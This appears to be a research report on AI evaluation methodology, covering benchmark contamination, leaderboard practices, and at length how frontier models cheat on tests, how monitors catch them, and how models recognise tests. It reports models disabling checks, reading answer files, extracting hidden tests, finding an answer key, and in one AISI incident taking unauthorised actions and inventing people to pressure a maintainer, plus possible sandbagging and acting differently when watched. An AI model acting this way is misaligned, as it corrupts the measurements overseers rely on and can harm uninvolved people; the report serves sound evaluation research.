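Arena used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so the published rating included the votes used to choose which version to release. It then promised to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. If a company tested exactly ten, its rating could still start about 1.5 standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues want a limit of perhaps three versions at a time, with every score published.

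*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) recommends another remedy, the Ladder algorithm. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the company's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This hides small gains that come from luck, but also small gains that are real.

### Keeping the questions secret

The easiest defence is a marker string, or canary string, a unique run of characters that a benchmark's designers put in every file. Developers can then remove any text that contains it from their training data. A model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for markers and password-protecting published tests. Neither helps if someone copies a question into a blog post without the marker. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that paraphrases, fragments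 of solutions and discussions can remain in the data even after a developer has removed every exact copy.

Designers can also keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Such checks found many faulty tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Publishing a sample of the questions lets outsiders judge their quality, and a gap between scores on the published and hidden parts can reveal contamination.

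When a model runs on the computers of its developer or another company, that company receives every question the tester sends, even if the test is unpublished. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but a specialist or a strong model could work out many of the answers. Testers sometimes call a test semi-private once they have sent it to such companies. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to developers in this way. They believed that developers typically don't train on such data, but held back a few finished problems in case the others leaked. A tester who can download a model and run it on a private machine doesn't have to share the questions.

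Developers can collect a large amount of Chatbot Arena data through their own interfaces. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from its comparisons. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 prompts from the same source, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that ratings from human voters would rise as much.

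### Keeping the questions new

Designers can also replace the questions regularly, or draw them at random from a growing pool, as Spiesberger and colleagues suggest. New questions are expensive, and each set must be as hard as the last for scores to be comparable over time. Small sets also give imprecise scores. The benchmark built on AIME, an American mathematics exam, gets only 30 questions a year, so a score of 50% on one year's questions has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

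Some designers collect new questions that current models fail. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a mathematical proof that this method can stop producing progress after a few rounds.

A program can easily write new questions by changing the details in a template. TripLogic could change Rosa's destination and the number of days for every test, which would make the old answer useless. But Zhang and colleagues point out that new numbers cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned how to solve one version can probably solve them all, so templates protect against memorised answers but not against training on the same kind of question.

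### Blind testing by NIST

A third party can keep the questions from developers by running the models itself. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests the models and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The questions stay hidden only if each model runs on machines its developer can't monitor.

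The programme began with three tests and the results of one model. The tests, which NIST describes as image analysis, involve quantum devices, genetic data and events in videos. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. For now, the programme can't replace the coding and reasoning benchmarks that developers usually report.

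### Giving every model the same practice

Keeping tests secret and renewing them doesn't stop developers from practising on similar tasks. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the problem to an exam in which a weaker student has prepared more than a stronger one. To find the stronger student, the examiner has to adjust for the difference in preparation.

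Training on even a few examples of a task may raise a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) compares Vicuna and Alpaca, two early chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's additional training data included 33 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and it scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on that task. Alpaca, whose additional data included none, scored 3.1% higher than LLaMA. The two models differed in other ways, so these examples may not explain the whole gap.

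Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried equal practice on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same practice questions, used separate questions to choose the best trained version, and then ran the test. They measured how well the rankings from two benchmarks agreed with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

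C is the number of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

Agreement between benchmarks alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right for every purpose. After practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with the computing power used to train the models. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and different benchmarks can easily rank a very large model above a very small one. Their rankings of two frontier models of similar size would probably agree less.

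The choice of practice questions can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. In their alternative, the model first learns from a single example with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without the answer key, and earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. To check that this didn't just fit the model to those questions, they let models practise on half of the test and found almost the same accuracy on the other half.

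Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. Those versions had scored about 27 points higher on average, but most of that lead disappeared once every model had practised the task. Wang and Heckel infer that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek's stronger R1 model kept an advantage, so the extra training sometimes improved models in ways that practice couldn't.

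Someone who wants to use a model without further training still needs its score without practice, because a model that already knows how to approach the task is more useful from the start. Giving models equal practice before the test is better suited to choosing one to train further. This costs more than an ordinary test, and many benchmarks have no practice questions. It is also hard to do with many frontier models because some companies don't let customers train their models easily.

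## What can be done when models cheat during a test?

Secret or newly written questions guard against a model having memorized the answers in training, but they don't stop an agent from cheating during the test. An agent with internet access may look up the answer, and one that can edit files may tamper with the software that grades its work.

Evaluators define cheating differently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to reach a task's goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, even if the attempt fails. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, count only cases where the model solved the task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how its designers built it. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that a solution the evaluator didn't intend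 spoils the measurement, whatever the model understood. Neither organisation uses the word to imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

### Three ways to cheat

The simplest way for a model to cheat is to find the solution. CAISI caught agents reading online walkthroughs of hacking exercises and looking up newer versions of programs whose bugs they had to fix. Agents can also find answers inside the test environment, as they did when CAISI once left the solution to an exercise in a settings file. Unlike contamination in training, this kind of cheating can happen even if the answer appeared after the model's training ended.

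An agent can also exploit the grader. One of CAISI's tasks was to repair a program in which an internal check kept failing. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check, and the tests passed. Some CVE-Bench tasks require an agent to make a server unresponsive through a particular vulnerability. Several models overloaded the server instead, and the grader gave them credit because it checked only whether the server was still responding.

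A model that leaves its permitted environment can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' hacking filters turned off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

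### When the rules are unclear

Some cases are open to dispute because the evaluator never stated the rule. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench didn't say that the agent had to use the vulnerability, so overloading the server broke no rule. The same instructions forbade looking up more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. This put a model that followed the instructions literally at a disadvantage.

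Other cases are unclear because the agent did some of the work or was open about the shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put reference solutions in a folder where agents could find them. Claude Opus 5, which had not been told to avoid the folder, used one of the files, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. GLM-5.2, which had been told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that running the programs in it might still be allowed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new open model, includes four runs in which the agent carried out the required procedure itself but succeeded only because of leaked information.

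### AISI's study of five models

In its July 2026 study, AISI measured how often five models tried to cheat in hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network, while staying within a stated scope. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. Another language model, the monitor, checked the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and labelled both individual actions and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand.

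The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

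If the runs were independent, each rate would have a 95% margin of error of two to three percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. Earlier AISI figures in OpenAI's system card were 15% for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Sol, the opposite order.

AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. This assumes few false alarms remain, since each one would raise the rates. The rates count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised the models' scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those results.

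Asking the models about their attempts to cheat was unreliable. They didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and called them wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions because it decides when to reason in writing. Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and took it anyway.

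### CAISI's review of old transcripts

CAISI's review, published in late 2025, covered older models and counted only successful cheating. A tool built on language models searched the logs of past tests, and people confirmed every successful case it found. Models solved the task by cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and in about the same share of those from SWE-bench Verified. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, the figure was 4.8%, partly because several models found the same loopholes.

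Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right. Some edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't help because the grader restores the original tests before it marks the work. AISI's rates are therefore compatible with CAISI's much lower ones. CAISI could also have missed some cases. It warns against using its figures to compare models, because it didn't run every model on the same tasks the same number of times.

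### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can be frequent enough to make a result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

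METR wanted to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, but the estimate depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

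An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If s is the number of honest successes, f the number of honest failures and c the number of runs with cheating, the success rate without cheating would have been

rate = (s + uc) / (s + f + c)

where u is the share of the c runs that the model would have solved honestly. Nobody observes u, so each scoring rule has to assume a value for it.

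If a model solves three of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four, its score depends on how the cheating is counted. Counting it as failure gives 30%, which is too low if the model could have solved any of the four honestly. Counting it as success gives 70%, which is too high unless the model could have solved all four. Discarding those runs gives 3/6, or 50%. This assumes that the model would have solved the four tasks as often as the ones it attempted honestly, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Roth and colleagues did find more cheating on harder tasks.

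Discarding runs that involve cheating also removes data on long tasks, where METR has the least. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take people 16 hours or more. Without the discarded runs, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still reached a conclusion about risk. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

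This evidence was good enough to place Sol below a very high threshold, but it would be much weaker for a model close to the threshold. A trend can't rule out a sudden jump, and some of the scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review covered confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

### Measuring what the model can do without the shortcut

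An evaluator doesn't have to guess u if it can close the loophole and rerun the test. Jain did this in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the original SWE-Bench Pro and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix. Jain then hid the projects' later history and blocked internet access except for installing software. When the test was rerun, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

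Opus's original score was about 14 points too high. If Jain had made the usual correction and counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the score would have been about 32%, which is about 41 points too low. Opus could evidently have solved many of those tasks without looking up the fix. Some of the 14 points may come from SWE-Bench Pro's faulty tasks, which an agent could sometimes pass only by knowing the original fix.

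The effect varied widely between models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Comparing the original scores would therefore have favoured the models that looked up more answers.

Blocking the internet can also prevent legitimate work. CAISI found that agents mostly used it to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. After its July incident, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time, and began adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

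### Separating the grader and stating the rules

Keeping the agent away from the grader gives it fewer chances to cheat without necessarily making the task harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that a set of such protections cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. Stronger boundaries around the grader helped most, cutting exploits by 41.5% on their own, while restricting file access cut them by 36.9%.

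Clear rules help too, but some models follow them better than others. Roth and colleagues added a folder of solutions and hidden tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, along with software that records whether an agent opens the files. With no added instruction, Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero.

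Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs without a warning and in 59.8% with a general warning. When the instructions named the folder and prohibited reading its contents, the model still read them in 16.3% of runs. The general warning is the most realistic condition, because an evaluator who knew where the loophole was could close it.

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicated that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note they reproduce only explains what the files are for. Their method also misses any cheating that doesn't involve the folder.

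### Attacking the benchmark before release

Designers can look for loopholes by trying to cheat on the test themselves. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which automates this by directing a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, check it for eight common kinds of flaw and build a working attack. The attack must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

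BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, its attacks earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a flaw in the shared grading software could expose every task.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack on them again. The repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but new attacks worked on most tasks in several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that small repairs can't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

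Benchmarks can still have loopholes after people carefully repair them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attack on 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the version on which Opus 5 scored 99.4%. On 23 of them, a deliberately wrong solution passed the tests, such as a program that handled only the 16 cases in the tests. The audit produced a working fix for all 23.

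These attacks show how much a model could cheat, which can be far more than it actually does. *K2-Horizon* used a judge model to review the 500 attempts that its model passed on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The judge attributed 24 of those passes (4.8%) to cheating, and all 24 came from ten of the 89 tasks.

### Reading the transcripts

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that a score alone can't show whether a model cheated, because it doesn't show how the model earned it. Someone has to read the transcript, but long agent runs produce too much text for people to read in full. CAISI therefore has several models review each transcript and combines their judgements. These models work better when they are given the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. They cite the number of the suspicious message so that a person can check it quickly.

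Reviewers can mistake incompetence for cheating. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had a small agent match orders to delivery records. The agent could raise the score it saw by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete. To check whether this had inflated a score, Kezendirane replayed the run, undid the manipulation and recalculated the score. Of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures.

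One small monitor caught 13 of the 14 cheating attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With a different prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure. These rates are rough because there were so few attempts.

The false alarms matter because honest failures usually far outnumber cheating. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain cheating and the other 950 are honest failures. At these rates, the small monitor with its first prompt would flag about 46 runs with cheating and 543 without. Gemini would flag about 32 with cheating and 27 without. People could manage to check that many, but Gemini would miss the other 18 runs with cheating.

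A simple program that looked for the two known tricks did better than either model, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm. But it had no rule for a third trick, which was to add extra orders to the list and complete those. Gemini usually described this trick correctly, but flagged none of 25 new examples as manipulation. Evaluators can use programs to catch known tricks, but still need people to look for new ones.

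Comparing transcripts can reveal cheating that looks harmless in a single run. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues built Meerkat, a system that groups similar transcripts before an agent investigates them. It found nearly four times as many examples of cheating on Cybench as earlier audits. It also found that the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard used a scaffold that gave the model instruction files. On two tasks, the files clearly contained the exact answers. Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that mentioned these files with results from the next-best entry using the same model. The top entry's score then fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which put it in 14th place.

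### Which score to publish

Terminal-Bench's maintainers give an attempt a score of zero if the model exploits a loophole, but they remove the entry if the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent answers. They require a transcript for every successful attempt and have an agent review them all. Submitters can challenge its findings.

Scoring cheating as zero is simple and discourages it, but it can greatly understate ability, as Jain's results show. Publishing the raw score as well lets readers see how much the correction matters. Counting the 24 flagged passes as failures lowers the score of K2-Horizon's model from 70.2% (500/712) to 66.9%, so readers who disagree about the borderline cases can see that they make little difference. For Sol, the gap between 11 and 270 hours shows that neither number is reliable. If an evaluator can close the loophole and rerun the test, the new score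 is more informative than the raw or corrected one.

### A fault in the test or in the model?

Hao Wang, the lead researcher on BenchJack, told Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that people need to think much more carefully about how they design tests. The success of simple protections supports this view, as does the effect of instructions. Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the prompt told models to keep working without stopping, and METR also believes that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

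However, bad test design can't explain why models behave differently on the same tasks with the same instructions. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that how a company trains its model has a large influence. OpenAI suggests that Sol's cheating may come from training that made it more persistent and better at following instructions. Sol and Gemini also behaved differently from each other when Roth and colleagues explicitly told them not to read the folder.

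How often a model cheats on one test doesn't reliably predict how often it will cheat on another. Roth and colleagues ran four models on two tests of cheating besides their own. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where each task's tests contradict its instructions, but on no more than 2% of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Roth and colleagues' own tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench.

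Training may reduce the problem. OpenAI built a test based on an incident in which its models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face to get a benchmark's solution. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. METR had warned in June that if visible misbehaviour fell sharply in future models, they might have learned to avoid detection.

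An evaluator who wants to measure capability has to repair the test after a model cheats, no matter who is at fault. But if the evaluator wants to judge the model's tendencies, the wording of the rules matters a great deal. An agent that uses an unprotected file when no rule forbids it reveals little about its tendencies, whereas one that opens a file after being told not to may also ignore a user's instructions.

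AISI's July incident provides evidence for both views. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope, and AISI hadn't told it not to deceive people online. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended but still took unauthorised action.

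## What if a model knows it is being tested or holds back?

Reviewers can usually find cheating in a transcript, but a model that behaves better because it recognises a test may leave no sign of it there. People often confuse four different things here. Suppose an agent in a simulated company finds a file with evidence that its manager is committing fraud, and the manager tells it to delete the file.

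- The agent may recognise that the company isn't real. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness.
- It may say so, in its reasoning or its reply.
- It may act differently because of it, for example by keeping a file that it would have deleted in a real company.
- It may deliberately do badly at a task it could have completed, which is sandbagging.

AISI compared three Claude models on the first two, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the results:

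| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| When asked, recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was the least aware of the three.

Recognition is the biggest problem for propensity tests, because they are supposed to show what a model does when it thinks the situation is real. If a model recognises a share r of the test scenarios, misbehaves at rate a in those and at rate d in the others, then

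measured rate = ra + (1 − r)d

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests as tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize and in 10% of such situations in real use. The tester would measure a misbehavior rate of only 2.8%. Tests can also overstate misbehavior. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

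Test awareness is less of a problem for capability tests than for tests of how a model tends to behave. Recognising a physics exam doesn't make a model better at physics, so its score is still fair if it tries its best. The main danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, although recognising a test can occasionally help a model cheat.

### How well models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 test transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 transcripts of real use. For the benchmarks' agent tasks, each model produced its own transcripts, so it wasn't judging another model's behaviour. The transcripts of real use include public chatbot conversations and coding sessions that programmers had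 shared.

The researchers prepared 20 questions, such as whether a user or a grader was likely to receive the output. A question that works for one model can fail for another, so they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best combination for each model. A transcript's score s is the share of these questions to which the model answers "test". The model's overall result is

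AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ P(s_test = s_real)

This is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing earns 0.5.

| Model | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| Four open models from Chinese companies | 0.78 to 0.81 |
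| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |

The newest models from each company did best, though size may explain part of Anthropic's gain, since Haiku is its small model.

BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, was among the easiest to recognize as a test. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "test" to every question about it. The hardest was Petri, an automated audit in which another model improvises the user's side of the conversation. GPT-5.4 still answered "test" 62% of the time, Opus 4.6 91% and Gemini 97%. But these models also mistake a lot of real use for tests. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, about half of all answers were "test".

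The scores in that experiment also depended on which model wrote the transcript, and this accounted for 11% of their variation. Six models each judged sessions produced by all six, and every one rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. A study that takes its real conversations from one company's model and its tests from another's therefore partly measures whether models can tell two writing styles apart.

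To correct for this, Li and colleagues group the real transcripts by company and by type (chat or agent), and standardise the scores within each group. They rescale these to match the scores the judging model gives to its own family's transcripts, and then mix in a little of the result:

corrected score = 0.9 × original score + 0.1 × standardised score

They keep the correction small because some groups contain few transcripts. The correction raised the AUROC of the leading models by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing them close to their results on transcripts from their own family alone. The table above gives the uncorrected figures.

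Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one during a task. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) reported that 24 of 37 open models, most of them small, recognised tests better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 to its AUROC, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07. An earlier paper, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues), found that awareness clearly increased with size across 15 models, but it measured the models'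 internal activity instead of their answers.

Some of the 37 models mainly recognised the format. When the researchers also wrote real requests in the style of a benchmark, the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is no better than guessing.

They then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, worded in several ways. With the original wording, the models complied 18.0% of the time. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and adding instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Since both additions reduced compliance, the experiment shows that wording matters, but not that models behave better because they recognise a test.

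In August, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activity gave them a direction, v, scaled to length 1. They could then score any new prompt x by

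s(x) = a(x) · v

where a(x) is the list of numbers that represents the prompt at one layer of the model. At the best layer, this score separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal score barely predicted which responses did. The correlation never reached 0.19. As with Gemma, the internal score may partly reflect format, since benchmark questions and chats look different.

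Knecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves differently when its reasoning includes a statement that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites their finding that such statements have little effect on behaviour. They gave eight open reasoning models questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics, inserted a sentence about being tested into the reasoning or removed one, and let the model continue. Inserting the sentence a third of the way through changed almost nothing, but inserting it at the very start made answers to the political questions more noncommittal, by 11 percentage points. One explanation is that the answer is often settled early in the reasoning, before the test is mentioned.

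Other experiments did find an effect. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that models look safer than they are because of the test recognition they state. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about tests increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it.

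These results conflict less than they seem to, for three reasons. The first is that a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to add type hints (labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detected mention of tests from its reasoning, but it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

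Recognising a test can also push models in opposite directions, so an average over several models may hide the effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that strengthening one model's internal signal that it was being tested raised its compliance with harmful requests from 36% to 56%, while weakening the signal in another model raised compliance from 20% to 42%. Finally, a model that already behaves well on a benchmark has little room to improve when it recognises the test, and Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe answers were rare on their benchmark.

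A study that could settle the matter would give the same models the same tasks in test and real settings, and record their internal signals, statements and behaviour together. Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between their measures was statistically significant, so one type of measure is a poor substitute for the others.

Anthropic suppressed four internal signals related to tests in Opus 4.6, one at a time. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping people with harmful requests. In tests of blackmail and research sabotage, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

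### The model that identified its benchmark

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of how Opus 4.6 behaved on BrowseComp. As Vishwarupe and colleagues retell it, the model identified a question as oddly specific and full of constraints, as benchmark questions are. It then identified BrowseComp as the likely benchmark, found the answer key and used it. The model got around the test using the same web research skills that BrowseComp is meant to measure.

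The effect on the score was small. Anthropic ran an improved check and found three unintended solutions in the model's best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several agents, the check flagged 11 solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight. Some of these cases may not have involved recognising the benchmark.

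### The assessment that Apollo declined to give

Apollo Research received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, shortly before the model's release, to test for signs of misalignment. It found nothing egregious in preliminary tests, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time, so Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement that the testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

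AISI also tested an early version over three working days, and did report its results. It found no attempts to sabotage safety research, but warned that the model might behave differently outside the test. The model mentioned a test only 2.3% of the time in AISI's scenarios, so how often a model does this depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that, in its own tasks, frontier models hardly ever mentioned being tested.

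Apollo's decision was reasonable, but it would be a mistake to assess only models that don't mention being tested. Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned tests unprompted, but when AISI asked, it recognised nearly half of the test conversations. Such a rule would give an advantage to models that recognise a test but don't say so.

### Making tests more realistic

Testers can make tests harder to tell from real use. Anthropic gave 9,000 of its staff's past programming requests to Opus 4.6, looked for sabotage and found none. By the 3/n rule for clean records, the true rate on such requests is probably below one in 3,000, if the check would have caught every case and the requests were independent. But ordinary programming requests rarely give a model a reason to sabotage anything, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave when it had one.

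Past conversations also contain traces of the model that wrote them. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, replaces only the final reply, so the earlier replies still come from the original model. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages, and which model wrote the original conversation still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations written by a model from the same family as the one being tested.

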